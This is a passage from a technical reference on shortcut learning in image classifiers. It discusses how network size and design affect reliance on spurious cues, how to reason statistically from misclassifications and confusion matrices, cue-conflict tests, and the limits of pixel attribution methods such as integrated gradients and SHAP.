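- More capacity increased reliance in some studies. Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks. *Generative vs Discriminative*, a paper on text classifiers, cites a 2020 result by Sagawa and colleagues that having more weights than the data require makes reliance on spurious features worse. Hidayat's larger networks also relied more on the photographs, though not in proportion to their size.
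- Other work points the other way. *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) reported that shortcut learning was common in vision transformers, especially in simpler models and on small datasets. *When Data Imbalance Helps* attributes the ability to overcome a shortcut to capable models.

A larger network may rely on the shortcut more or less than a smaller one, because it can use the extra capacity either to memorise the exceptions, the training examples where the shortcut fails, or to learn the intended feature. On LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, a linear classifier can only use the shortcut. A somewhat larger network can learn the right rule, while a very large one trained on a handful of exceptions can memorise them instead. If so, the effect of size depends on the number of exceptions and the difficulty of the intended feature, and comparing two sizes on one dataset can't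 establish a general rule. This remains a conjecture, because none of the studies varied size, number of exceptions and difficulty together.

### White patches and network design

Design can matter as much as size, because it affects which cues are easy to extract. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to every training image, in a different place for each class, so a network could find the right label from the patch's position alone.

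All the networks were almost perfect on test images with the patches and much worse on those without them. On all four datasets, the gap was largest for vision transformers, smaller for fully connected networks and smallest for convolutional ones. The convolutional networks' advantage may come from their built-in tolerance to shifts, so it may not carry over to cues that don't depend on position. In the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, the ResNet relied on colour less than the other two designs did, but colour was still its main cue.

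Suhail and Sethi also used network inversion, which reconstructs images from a trained classifier. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce images that the classifier assigned to a chosen class. Other terms in the generator's loss kept the images varied, smooth and stable under small disturbances. The images reconstructed from convolutional networks retained some features of the real objects. Those from fully connected networks mixed such features with the patches, and those from transformers were distorted and consisted mostly of patches.

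The reconstructions are consistent with the accuracy gaps, but they are weaker evidence. Any image that gets the desired label counts as a success for the generator, so a picture of a patch shows only that the patch is enough for that label, not that the classifier would ignore a shoe if one were present. The comparison also relies on judging the pictures by eye.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) published a later version under the same title, adding shortcuts based on brightness and a test of positional encodings, the numbers that give a transformer the position of each image patch. According to the abstract, transformers without these encodings in particular almost entirely ignored the real image features. In the results section, however, transformers with the encodings relied on the white patches most, and those without them came close to convolutional networks. The results section's account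 makes more sense for a cue that consists of a position, because a transformer without the encodings has little information about where anything is. The abstract's claim could still be true of the brightness shortcuts, for which the paper doesn't compare designs separately.

### Learning rates and batches

Both versions report that a high learning rate, meaning large training steps, made the networks rely more on the patches. Suhail and colleagues suggest that fast training settles on the easiest features, while small steps leave time to find others. But they also found that reliance grew as training went on, so the networks with a low rate may have relied less on the patches only because they hadn't trained as far.

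Noise in training may have a different effect, depending on its source. Most training computes each step from a small random batch of images, which makes the steps noisier than if they used the whole training set. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured MNIST digits and found that the networks relied mainly on colour at first and on the digit's shape later. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. In their theory, which assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two cues, training on the whole set at each step also favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the intended feature. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias.

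Larger steps and smaller batches both make training noisier, but they had different effects on shortcuts. A difference between the datasets may explain this. In the white-patch experiments, the patch indicated the correct class for every training image, so nothing in the data could push a network away from using it. Some of the coloured digits had a colour that pointed to the wrong class, and a small batch that happens to contain several of them pushes the network towards using the digit's shape.

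## What a wrong prediction can show

Test digits whose colour matches the wrong class can also help show whether a network uses a colour shortcut. Suppose each digit had its own colour in the training images, with threes always red and sevens always green. The intended feature is shape, but the network could learn to use colour instead.

### The argument from errors

The argument has three premises:

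1. On a red 3, shape and colour both point to 3. A network that uses either cue should answer 3, so a correct answer doesn't tell us which one it used.
2. On a green 3, shape points to 3 and colour points to 7. A network that relies on shape should answer 3, and one that relies on colour should answer 7.
3. A network that relies on shape will sometimes misread a green 3, but nothing ties its mistakes to the colour green.

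If the network answers 7, the error therefore favours the colour hypothesis. How strongly it does so depends on how often each kind of network would make that particular error. Suppose that 90% of a colour user's errors name the colour's class, while a shape user's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes. The ratio of the two probabilities is

0.9 / (1/9) = 8.1,

so one such error favours colour by 8.1 to 1. Three independent ones favour it by 8.1³, or about 531 to 1. An error that names any other wrong class counts the opposite way, by (8/9) / 0.1, or 8.9 to 1, so one error of each kind nearly cancel out.

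These ratios multiply the odds we started with. Someone who thought the odds were 100 to 1 against a colour shortcut should give it a probability of about 7% after one such error and 84% after three.

The figure of 531 depends on the errors being independent. If one person wrote all three digits in the same unusual way, the three errors are closer to a single observation, and the ratio is closer to 8.1. The 90% is also an assumption. With the rough estimate of 59% for a single network in Hidayat's experiment, three errors would favour the shortcut by about 150 to 1.

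### Confusion matrices as a baseline

Classifiers confuse some pairs of classes more often than others. A confusion matrix shows this by counting the images for each combination of true class (row) and predicted class (column). The network in *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* misread about 204 of 14,000 MNIST digits. Ten classes allow 90 kinds of error, so an even spread would give two or three images of each kind. The network read 12 threes as eights, 10 fours as nines and 10 nines as fours. Together with fives read as threes and sevens read as twos, these made up almost a quarter of the errors.

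The imbalance is greater for clothing. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with about six million weights, on Fashion-MNIST. The network classified 759 of 1,000 coats correctly. It labelled 132 of the other 241 as shirts and 68 as pullovers, leaving 41 across the other seven classes.

Suppose we suspect that a similar network uses a background shortcut, and it misclassifies a coat on a background that appeared with another class in training. The table uses GoogLeNet's errors on coats instead of the even spread, and keeps the assumed 90% for a network that uses the shortcut.

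| Class that the background points to | Share of ordinary coat errors | One error favours the shortcut by | Three errors favour it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 55% | 1.6 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Pullover | 28% | 3.2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| One of the other seven, on average | 2.4% | 37 to 1 | about 50,000 to 1 |

A coat misclassified as a shirt provides almost no evidence, while a coat misclassified as a bag would provide much stronger evidence than the even-spread calculation suggests. The same caution applies to the sandal that Zeng and colleagues' network labelled an ankle boot, because *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) also reports moderate confusion among sandals, sneakers and ankle boots.

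The baseline has to come from a network that doesn't use the suspected shortcut. If it comes from the network being tested, the confusion matrix already includes any effect of the shortcut, and that effect will look normal. When the backgrounds were added to the images, a researcher can train a second network of the same design on the images without them and use its confusion matrix as the baseline. Hidayat trained such a network to check whether the digits were legible.

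Accurate digit networks make so few errors that most cells in their confusion matrices are empty. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) therefore use near misses as well as errors. They find the typical set of ten output probabilities for each digit and measure how close the outputs for images of other digits come to it. They also distort the MNIST test images in 12 ways, including blur, fog and noise, at ten strengths each, for a total of 1.21 million images with the originals. But each entry in their matrix depends on the single closest image, so one odd digit can determine it. Fog and blur may also cause confusions that clean images don't.

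### Ambiguous images and wrong labels

Some errors reveal little about the network because the image itself is hard to read. In *Class maps for visualizing classification results* (2020), a classifier got 151 of 5,958 handwritten twos wrong. The ones the researchers picked out for inspection were very badly written. One was almost a closed circle, and the classifier labeled it 0. That error is weak evidence of a roundness shortcut, because a classifier that used the whole shape might well have given the same answer.

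Two classes of clothing may differ by a detail that is hard to see at 28 by 28 pixels. According to *DCNFIS* (2023), only a zip or a row of buttons separates coats from pullovers. The same paper shows a long-sleeved T-shirt that its network classified as a pullover. Its analysis suggests that long sleeves count strongly against "T-shirt" in this network. The error points to a cue, but that cue is part of the garment's shape.

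The label can also be wrong. If someone has labelled a clear 0 as a 6, every good network will appear to misread a 6 as 0, whichever cue it uses. Estimates of how often this happens in MNIST differ widely. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) examined all 84 test digits that its classifier got "wrong" and judged 60 of them to be mislabelled, along with 52 of 93 sampled Fashion-MNIST errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 100 suspicious MNIST test labels and showed each image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, which was true of only 15 labels.

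Even if all 15 were among the 84 errors, they would make up 18%, compared with 71% in the other study. The lower figure seems more credible because five independent judges are a better check than a research team examining its own classifier's errors. However, the algorithm may have missed some bad labels. By either estimate, wrong labels are far more common among the errors than in the test set as a whole.

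The problem gets worse among images that many networks get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, using a later relabelling by people as the truth. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs, but for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in one group missed. By these figures, the whole group missed about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the photographs that the whole group missed were correctly labelled, showed a single object, and were missed by every classifier.

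Checking the labels doesn't replace a good baseline, because doubtful labels and ordinary confusions often involve the same classes. The doubtful Fashion-MNIST labels in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) are mostly mix-ups among shirts, tops, dresses, pullovers and coats.

### Errors picked by hand

Someone who suspects a colour shortcut cannot confirm it by picking out three green digits that the network read as 7. Suppose the network made 100 errors on digits with misleading colours. It would predict the colour's class in about 11 of them if the errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong digits, and in about 90 if it used colour as assumed. Three examples are easy to find in either case, so the test is the share of all 100 errors in which the network predicted the colour's class.

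People also tend to see a common theme in a group of errors even when the theme doesn't explain them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They showed 15 participants groups of images that the model had got wrong and asked them to describe where it fails (for example, "stop signs in snow"). Two of the three grouping methods used clustering algorithms, and the third picked errors at random. The researchers then collected up to 40 images that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right, and compared its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the object in general.

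Participants' descriptions were correct more often when based on clusters of errors than on random errors. But a description that fitted more of the images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct, and participants often described the same cluster differently. A model may fail on a few snowy stop signs and still recognise most other snowy stop signs. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore uses clusters to suggest hypotheses and a separate method to gather all the images that each hypothesis covers.

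### Shortcuts that cause no errors

Errors can't expose a shortcut that works on every test image. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes a 2019 experiment in which each MNIST training digit had one extra pixel, whose position indicated the class. Accuracy was 100% with the pixel and 13% on test digits without it. An analyst who had only test images with the pixel would have had no errors to examine. There would also have been almost no errors on images with the white patches that Suhail and colleagues added to digits and clothing.

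Animal experiments can mislead in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. The rats had seemed to be distinguishing subtle differences in colour, but this apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

Removing a cue produces errors, but the wrong label may not be the class that the cue stood for. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned from pictures of sheep with a red square in the corner and pictures of cows without one. It then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. The absence of the square apparently acted as a cue for "cow", and an analyst would see nothing in the test image that pointed to a red square. Before counting errors, we need to work out how a model that relied on the shortcut would label images without the cue.

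Researchers can find candidate shortcuts without any wrong predictions by searching the data for cues. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, compressed each image into 10 or 32 numbers and checked which differed most between classes. They then varied those numbers one at a time and looked at how the reconstructed image changed. In a set of lemon photographs, one number controlled the zoom, and bad lemons tended to appear in close-up. In all six datasets tested, a person had to inspect only the top three numbers to find the shortcut. The method shows that a cue predicts the label, which Müller and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut. A person still has to decide whether the cue is legitimate, and only a test of the classifier can show whether it relies on the cue.

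### Cue-conflict images

A researcher who already suspects a cue can test it without waiting for an informative error, by making cue-conflict images, such as the green 3, in which the cue indicates the wrong class. Dagaev and colleagues, who had added coloured lines to some CIFAR-10 photographs, made a complete test set of this kind by putting each class's line on images of the opposite class.

In such a test, correct answers are also evidence. The ratio of 8.1 was based only on wrong answers, so it didn't account for how often each network makes errors. Suppose instead that a network relying on shape gets 97% of the cue-conflict digits right and spreads the other 3% evenly, while a network relying on colour predicts the class associated with the colour 80% of the time and the correct class 15% of the time.

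| Answer to a green 3 | Shape user | Colour user | What one answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 15% | Shape, by 6.5 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.33% | 80% | Colour, by 240 to 1 |
| Any other digit | 2.67% | 5% | Colour, by 1.9 to 1 |

A real network may use both cues, so the useful result is how often it gives each answer over many images, rather than its answer to one.

Poorly made cue-conflict images can mislead, and so can the way they are scored. The best-known set, by Geirhos and colleagues, gives the shape of one object the surface texture of another. One image shows a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks label an elephant. The usual score is the number of answers that name the shape, divided by the number that name either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises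 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

The list of permitted answers also affects the result. The standard evaluation counts only a small set of classes, so a network whose top answer was "rabbit" can get credit for its second choice, "cat". When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks use all their labels, the networks named the shape on 4% of the images, the texture on 21%, and something else on the rest. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Shape's share of the shape and texture answers, calculated from these averages, rises from 16% to 40%, although the networks and images are the same.

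The two cues were also not equally clear, since people agreed fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures included colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. A prediction of the texture's class may therefore come from an outline.

Kim and colleagues address these problems by choosing classes that people recognise easily, showing shape and texture in separate images, and scoring each cue on its own over all the labels. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. Digits on photographs avoid some of these problems because the digit and the photograph come from separate images. But the researcher still needs to check that a network can recognise each alone, and should report both rates instead of their ratio.

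### Checking the correct predictions

Correct predictions on ordinary images also need checking, because a shortcut usually gives the right answer on them. For example, a list of the errors made by Lapuschkin and colleagues' Fisher vector classifier would have left out the horse photographs that it got right because of the copyright tag. Editing out the tag revealed that the classifier relied on it.

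Another option is to compare the network with one trained without the suspected cue. If both get the same images right and wrong, the cue may not be needed to explain the errors. Some of this agreement will be coincidence. Two networks that are each right on 95% of images would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them even if their errors were unrelated (0.95² + 0.05²). Geirhos and Meding (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measure only the agreement beyond that level, which they call error consistency. They describe it as a necessary condition for two systems to use similar strategies. It isn't sufficient, because wrong labels also make different networks fail on the same images.

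### From a cluster of errors to an edited image

In a hypothetical example, a network misreads 20 of 1,000 sixes and labels 16 of those 20 as 0. It might be treating a closed loop as a sign of 0 and giving too little weight to the stem of the 6.

The next step is to find a baseline. Gupta (2020), in *Digit Recognition Using Convolution Neural Network*, gives a full confusion matrix for a network that was 99.15% accurate. According to the paper's text, it misread four sixes and labelled two of them 0. The labels on the matrix imply that rows and columns are the other way round, which would make it three of eight. With b for the baseline share of zeros among the errors, and again assuming 90% for a shortcut user, the 20 errors favour the shortcut by

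(0.9¹⁶ × 0.1⁴) / (b¹⁶ × (1 − b)⁴).

This is about 19 to 1 if b is 2/4 and about 800 to 1 if b is 3/8. Four or eight errors are too few to estimate the baseline reliably, so it would be better to pool the errors of many networks.

Researchers can train a network without background photographs, but they can't remove the loops from sixes, because the loop is part of what makes the digit a six. The baseline networks may therefore also rely too much on loops, and comparing against them would then hide the shortcut, even with pooling.

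The researcher should first ask people who don't know the network's predictions to read the 20 images, mixed with sixes that it classified correctly, and set aside any that they read as zeros. If the remaining images have short stems, the researcher can form a more specific hypothesis that the network classifies a 6 as a 0 when the loop is closed and the stem is short. The researcher should then collect all sixes of that kind, including those the network classified correctly, and check whether accuracy on them is lower than on other sixes.

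Lower accuracy could still mean either that the network makes little use of the stem or that it uses the stem normally but these images show too little of it. Editing the images can distinguish these explanations, as long as people still read every edited digit as a 6.

| Edit to a 6 that the network reads as 0 | If it largely ignores the stem | If the stem was merely too short |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the stem by a few pixels | Still reads 0 | Changes to 6 |
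| Cut a small gap in the loop | Score for 0 falls sharply | Score for 0 falls only a little |
| Thin the loop by the same amount of ink without opening it | Little change | Little change |

Thinning the loop is a control, because any unusual edit may change a network's prediction. The researcher should also shorten the stems of sixes that the network classifies correctly, stopping while people can still recognise the digits. If the network then classifies many of these as 0, the problem goes beyond the original 20 images.

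Even then, the loop can't be the only cue, since a 0 also has a loop and the network still classifies 98% of sixes correctly. These edits could show at most that the loop outweighs a short stem. If lengthening the stem restores the 6 and opening the loop makes little difference, the errors came from short stems rather than a roundness shortcut.

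## Pixel attributions and what they miss

Editing the loop or stem of a misread 6 tests one hypothesis at a time, and someone has to think of each hypothesis first. Attribution maps could remove that step because they score every pixel at once. If a network misread a 6 because of its loop, the pixels in the loop should get high scores. But attribution methods define a pixel's contribution in different ways, and some give an empty pixel a score of zero however much the network depends on it.

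### Formulas for crediting pixels

Let f(x) be the score that a network gives one class for an image x, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and let x(i) be the brightness of pixel i. The simplest attribution is the gradient map, which gives each pixel the slope of the score:

gradient(i) = ∂f / ∂x(i).

A slope of 3 means that brightening the pixel slightly raises the score by three times as much. In a linear classifier the slopes are the weights, so every image gets the same map. Gradient times input makes the map depend on the image:

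credit(i) = x(i) × ∂f / ∂x(i).

For a linear classifier, these credits and the bias add up to the score. In a deeper network, the slope at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the score rises by 4 per unit of a pixel's brightness until the pixel reaches half brightness, then stays level. At full brightness the slope is 0, so the pixel gets no credit, although switching it off would lower the score by 2.

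Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope along a straight path that leads to the image from a reference image x′, the baseline:

credit(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ [∂f / ∂x(i) at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

With a black baseline, the average slope in the example is 2, so the pixel gets credit for its 2 points. The credits for all pixels in the image add up to f(x) − f(x′). Programs approximate the integral with a sum. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) uses 32 steps.

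Occlusion works without slopes. It covers a region R with a reference value and records how much score the image loses:

credit(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered).

Each region needs its own run of the network, so covering a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with 4 by 4 squares takes 3,136 runs.

LIME and SHAP hide many regions at once. LIME divides the image into segments, blanks out random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from the segments that remain. Each segment's weight in that model measures its contribution to the score. SHAP reveals the pixels one at a time and averages each pixel's effect on the score over every possible order. Lin and Fukuyama explain that an image's SHAP values add up to its score minus the average score over the training set, and that with ten classes each pixel has ten values. Calculating these values exactly is impractical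 for hundreds of pixels, so programs estimate them from a sample of the combinations.

### Why the wrong class won

A map for the predicted class alone doesn't explain an error, because the same pixels may support the correct class just as strongly. It is better to explain the wrong class's lead,

d(x) = score(predicted class) − score(true class),

which is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. All the methods above can use d in place of f.

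The four-pixel classifier from the start of this reference gave class A a score of 2.5 and class C a score of 0. If C is the correct label, gradient times input gives these credits:

| Pixel | Brightness | Credit for A | Credit for C | Credit for A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
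| (Bias) | | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The top-left pixel accounts for the entire difference between the two scores. The bottom-left pixel raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher, but on a map for A alone it looks like part of the reason for the error.

The last column still omits a large part of why C lost, which is that the bottom-right pixel is dark. Class C has a weight of 2 on that pixel, and lighting it would cut A's lead from 2.5 to 0.5, but the pixel's credit is 0 because its brightness is 0.

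### The empty centre of a zero

A one-pixel example shows what pixel attributions can miss. Suppose the score for "zero" is 2 − 4x, where x is the brightness of the centre pixel. The centre of a typical 0 is empty, so x is 0 and the score is 2. Filling the pixel (x = 1) would lower the score to −2.

| Method | Reference value | Credit for the empty pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | −4 |
| Gradient times input | None | 0 |
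| Integrated gradients or occlusion | Black (0) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion | Grey (0.5) | +2 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion | White (1) | +4 |
| SHAP | Average brightness, here 0.4 | +1.6 |

Gradient times input multiplies the slope of −4 by a brightness of 0, and integrated gradients from a black baseline multiplies it by 0 − 0, so both give 0. With a white baseline, integrated gradients gives (0 − 1) × (−4) = +4, the full distance between −2 and 2. Each result is correct relative to its own reference value, so the zeros in the table do not mean that the classifier ignores the centre.

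The result also depends on how a program stores brightness. Many programs rescale images so that black is −1 and white is +1. If z is the rescaled brightness, the same score is −2z. An empty centre has z = −1, so gradient times input now gives it (−1) × (−2) = +2, although the picture and the prediction have not changed.

Switching to a white baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the bright pixels of the ring then equal the baseline and get no credit. Alber ran integrated gradients on one photograph with a black, a grey and a white baseline. The maps differed considerably, even though none of the baselines contains information about the photograph.

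Gradient times input gives black pixels no credit, which is a problem for digits and clothing because the suspected cues are often black: the empty centre of a 0, the gap between trouser legs, the margins around a garment. The 3 by 3 classifier that separated a ring from a bar had weights of +1 on either side of the centre and −2 on the centre itself. On a ring, gradient times input credits the two side pixels with 1 each and the centre with 0, so a reader would conclude that the classifier uses only the stroke. But filling the centre would lower the score from 2 to 0, as much as erasing both side pixels would.

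Tests of attribution methods can have the same bias. In a deletion test, the researcher overwrites the pixels with the highest credit and checks how fast the score falls. If the researcher overwrites them with black, deleting an empty centre that is already black changes nothing, so a map that rightly credits the centre scores badly. Picard, Boissin and colleagues found in *Back to the Baseline* that any baseline used in such a test favours some attribution methods over others.

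### A 3 labelled 2

Alber gives an example of how people read these maps. A convolutional network with over 99% accuracy on MNIST had labelled a 3 as a 2, and Alber compared maps from several methods for both classes. In the maps for "2", the top stroke and a stroke on the left counted strongly for that digit, and a break between the centre and the right-hand part did not count against it. In the maps for "3", the left stroke counted against that digit. Alber suggests that the network may give too little weight to whether lines are continuous, or that the training set may contain too few threes with such a stroke at the lower left.

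Alber then warns that all of these points are "presumptions", because they rest on a leap of faith that the explanations are meaningful. The account is plausible, meaning that it matches what a person expects a digit reader to use, but the maps alone can't establish its fidelity, which is how well it matches what the network actually responds to. The methods agreed about the top and left strokes, which Alber takes as a sign that they pick up similar signals in the network. This agreement gives the account some support, but less than you might expect from the number of maps, because many of the methods pass a signal backwards through the network in related ways.

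An easy test of the left stroke would be to erase it and, as a control, erase an equal amount elsewhere. The break is harder because it consists of dark pixels, which some methods would leave blank on the map whether or not the network used them. Only filling the break would show whether it matters.

### Cues the user doesn't know about

To test whether attributions reveal shortcuts, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

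They verified each network's reliance on a cue by editing images. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to another class, added the cue, and counted how many the network then assigned to the cue's class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

The next step was to compare attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All the images contained the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation computes the gradient but drops negative signals as they pass back through the network.

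| Method | Hands, network relies on the tag | Hands, sound network | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as much for networks that ignore it as for networks that rely on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps were even closer to the "only the tag" picture for the network that had not learned the shortcut than for the one that had. The gap between the two kinds of network was widest for the hands, and for the knees it was between 0.01 and 0.13.

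A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also have only images without one. On such images, three of the four methods gave maps that were weakly similar between the two kinds of network (0.32 to 0.42), and guided backpropagation gave fairly similar ones (0.64 to 0.75). In practice, the user can't treat weak similarity as a warning, because they have one network and no sound version to compare it with. Nor can any map highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The blurred background was harder still to detect, since none of the methods reliably revealed it even on images that had it.

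Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned half the groups about spurious cues to look for. For the classifier with the shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave a median of 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3, whether or not people had been warned. Only one group rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. People in that group had been warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of pixel maps.

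*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the opposite position in its subtitle, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also compares explanations of networks with and without the shortcut. This comparison shows whether the explanations differ in a usable way, but not whether a person with only one network would notice the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues make the best case for attributions. They conclude that the maps can confirm reliance on a cue if it is visible and the user already suspects it, and they advise computing the map on images that contain the cue and for the class that goes with it. This defence is reasonable, although the high scores for sound networks weaken it. Someone who suspects a tag can test it more directly by pasting it onto other images and counting how many labels change, which is how the researchers established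 whether a network relied on it. A map is more useful before that test, for finding cues to suspect.

Looking at one attribution map at a time may be part of the difficulty. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution, and uses a statistical test to compare three models' rankings over a whole dataset. This could reveal a cue that always sits in the same block, even if no one had identified it beforehand, but a cue that moves around would be harder to find.

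### Pixels that matter but predict nothing

A background pixel can get credit for a good reason that has nothing to do with a background shortcut. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case with two features. Let the label z be +1 or −1, and let η be a disturbance unrelated to it. The features are

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

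In an image, x₁ could be a garment pixel, η the lighting, and x₂ a background pixel under the same light. The background pixel alone can't predict the label better than guessing. But subtracting it from the garment pixel removes the lighting, so the score x₁ − x₂ always equals z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature.

If z is 1 and the lighting is 3, the garment pixel is 4 and the background pixel is 3. Gradient times input gives them attributions of +4 and −3. On the map, the classifier would appear to use the background nearly as much as the garment.

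Wilming and colleagues derive how several methods behave in a more general version of the example, where the two features contain random disturbances with correlation c. One method, permutation importance, shuffles a feature's values among the images and measures the increase in squared error. With disturbances of standard deviation 1 and c = 0.8, their formulas give the informative feature an importance of 2.34 and the suppressor 0.78. Gradients and pixel flipping (removing features and measuring how performance drops) also assign importance to the suppressor whenever the correlation isn't zero.

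Whether this credit is an error depends on what "importance" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the label, and by that standard the credit is an error. If importance means that the model relies on the feature, the credit is correct, since changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the score. Under either definition, a highlighted background doesn't prove that the network predicts the label from the background. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes this point about protected attributes such as gender, which a model may use only to remove unwanted variation from other features.

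A classifier that uses a suppressor can still fail under new conditions. If a flash adds 3 to the garment and nothing to the background, an item with z = −1 gets a score of 2, and the classifier mislabels it. The classifier relies on the garment and the background being lit the same way, which may not be true where the designers want to use it.

In the linear case, measuring how each feature varies together with the score avoids crediting suppressors. The score equals z and the background pixel x₂ equals η, which is unrelated to z, so x₂ gets 0. This doesn't carry over well to networks. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on 64-by-64-pixel images of T- and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds, where the informative pixels were known. Methods built on this idea did well in the linear task but poorly in most of the others. Most methods got worse when neighbouring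 background pixels varied together, as they do under uneven lighting. In two of the harder tasks with such backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the classifier located the informative pixels better than nearly all the attribution methods.

### Bright and sharp-edged watermarks

If an edge filter can do as well as an attribution method, an attribution map may highlight a watermark because it is conspicuous, whether or not the network relies on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this by training convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did.

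Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They scored 92.3 at ranking dogs above cats (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) on test images similar to the training images, but only 79.0 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89 on both tests.

The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. For five methods, Clark and colleagues measured the ratio of the average credit inside the watermarked area to the average over the whole image. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while a comparison of the first two versions showed that whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most credit in the networks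 trained without watermarks.

The researchers then stored the same images with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks performed equally well, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the network layer by layer) now attributed less to the watermarked area than before the watermark was added. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. The dependence on encoding in the empty-pixel example therefore also occurs in full-sized networks.

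Clark and colleagues argue that earlier successes need re-examination, including Lapuschkin and colleagues' use of layer-wise relevance propagation to find the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The map of the tag is weaker evidence than it seemed, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the finding by editing the tag out of one image and into another, so it doesn't depend on the map. The 2026 experiment used absolute values, which discard whether a pixel counted for or against a class. A signed map of how each pixel affected the score for "dog" relative to "cat" might have separated the networks better.

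### Credit inside and outside the object

A common rule of thumb is that pixel attributions should fall on the object, and that attributions on the background indicate a faulty classifier. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. They made six datasets. Three showed each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used randomly chosen urban or natural backgrounds. Within each group, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied.

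They trained three networks on each dataset and measured

object share = positive credit inside the sign / positive credit in the whole image,

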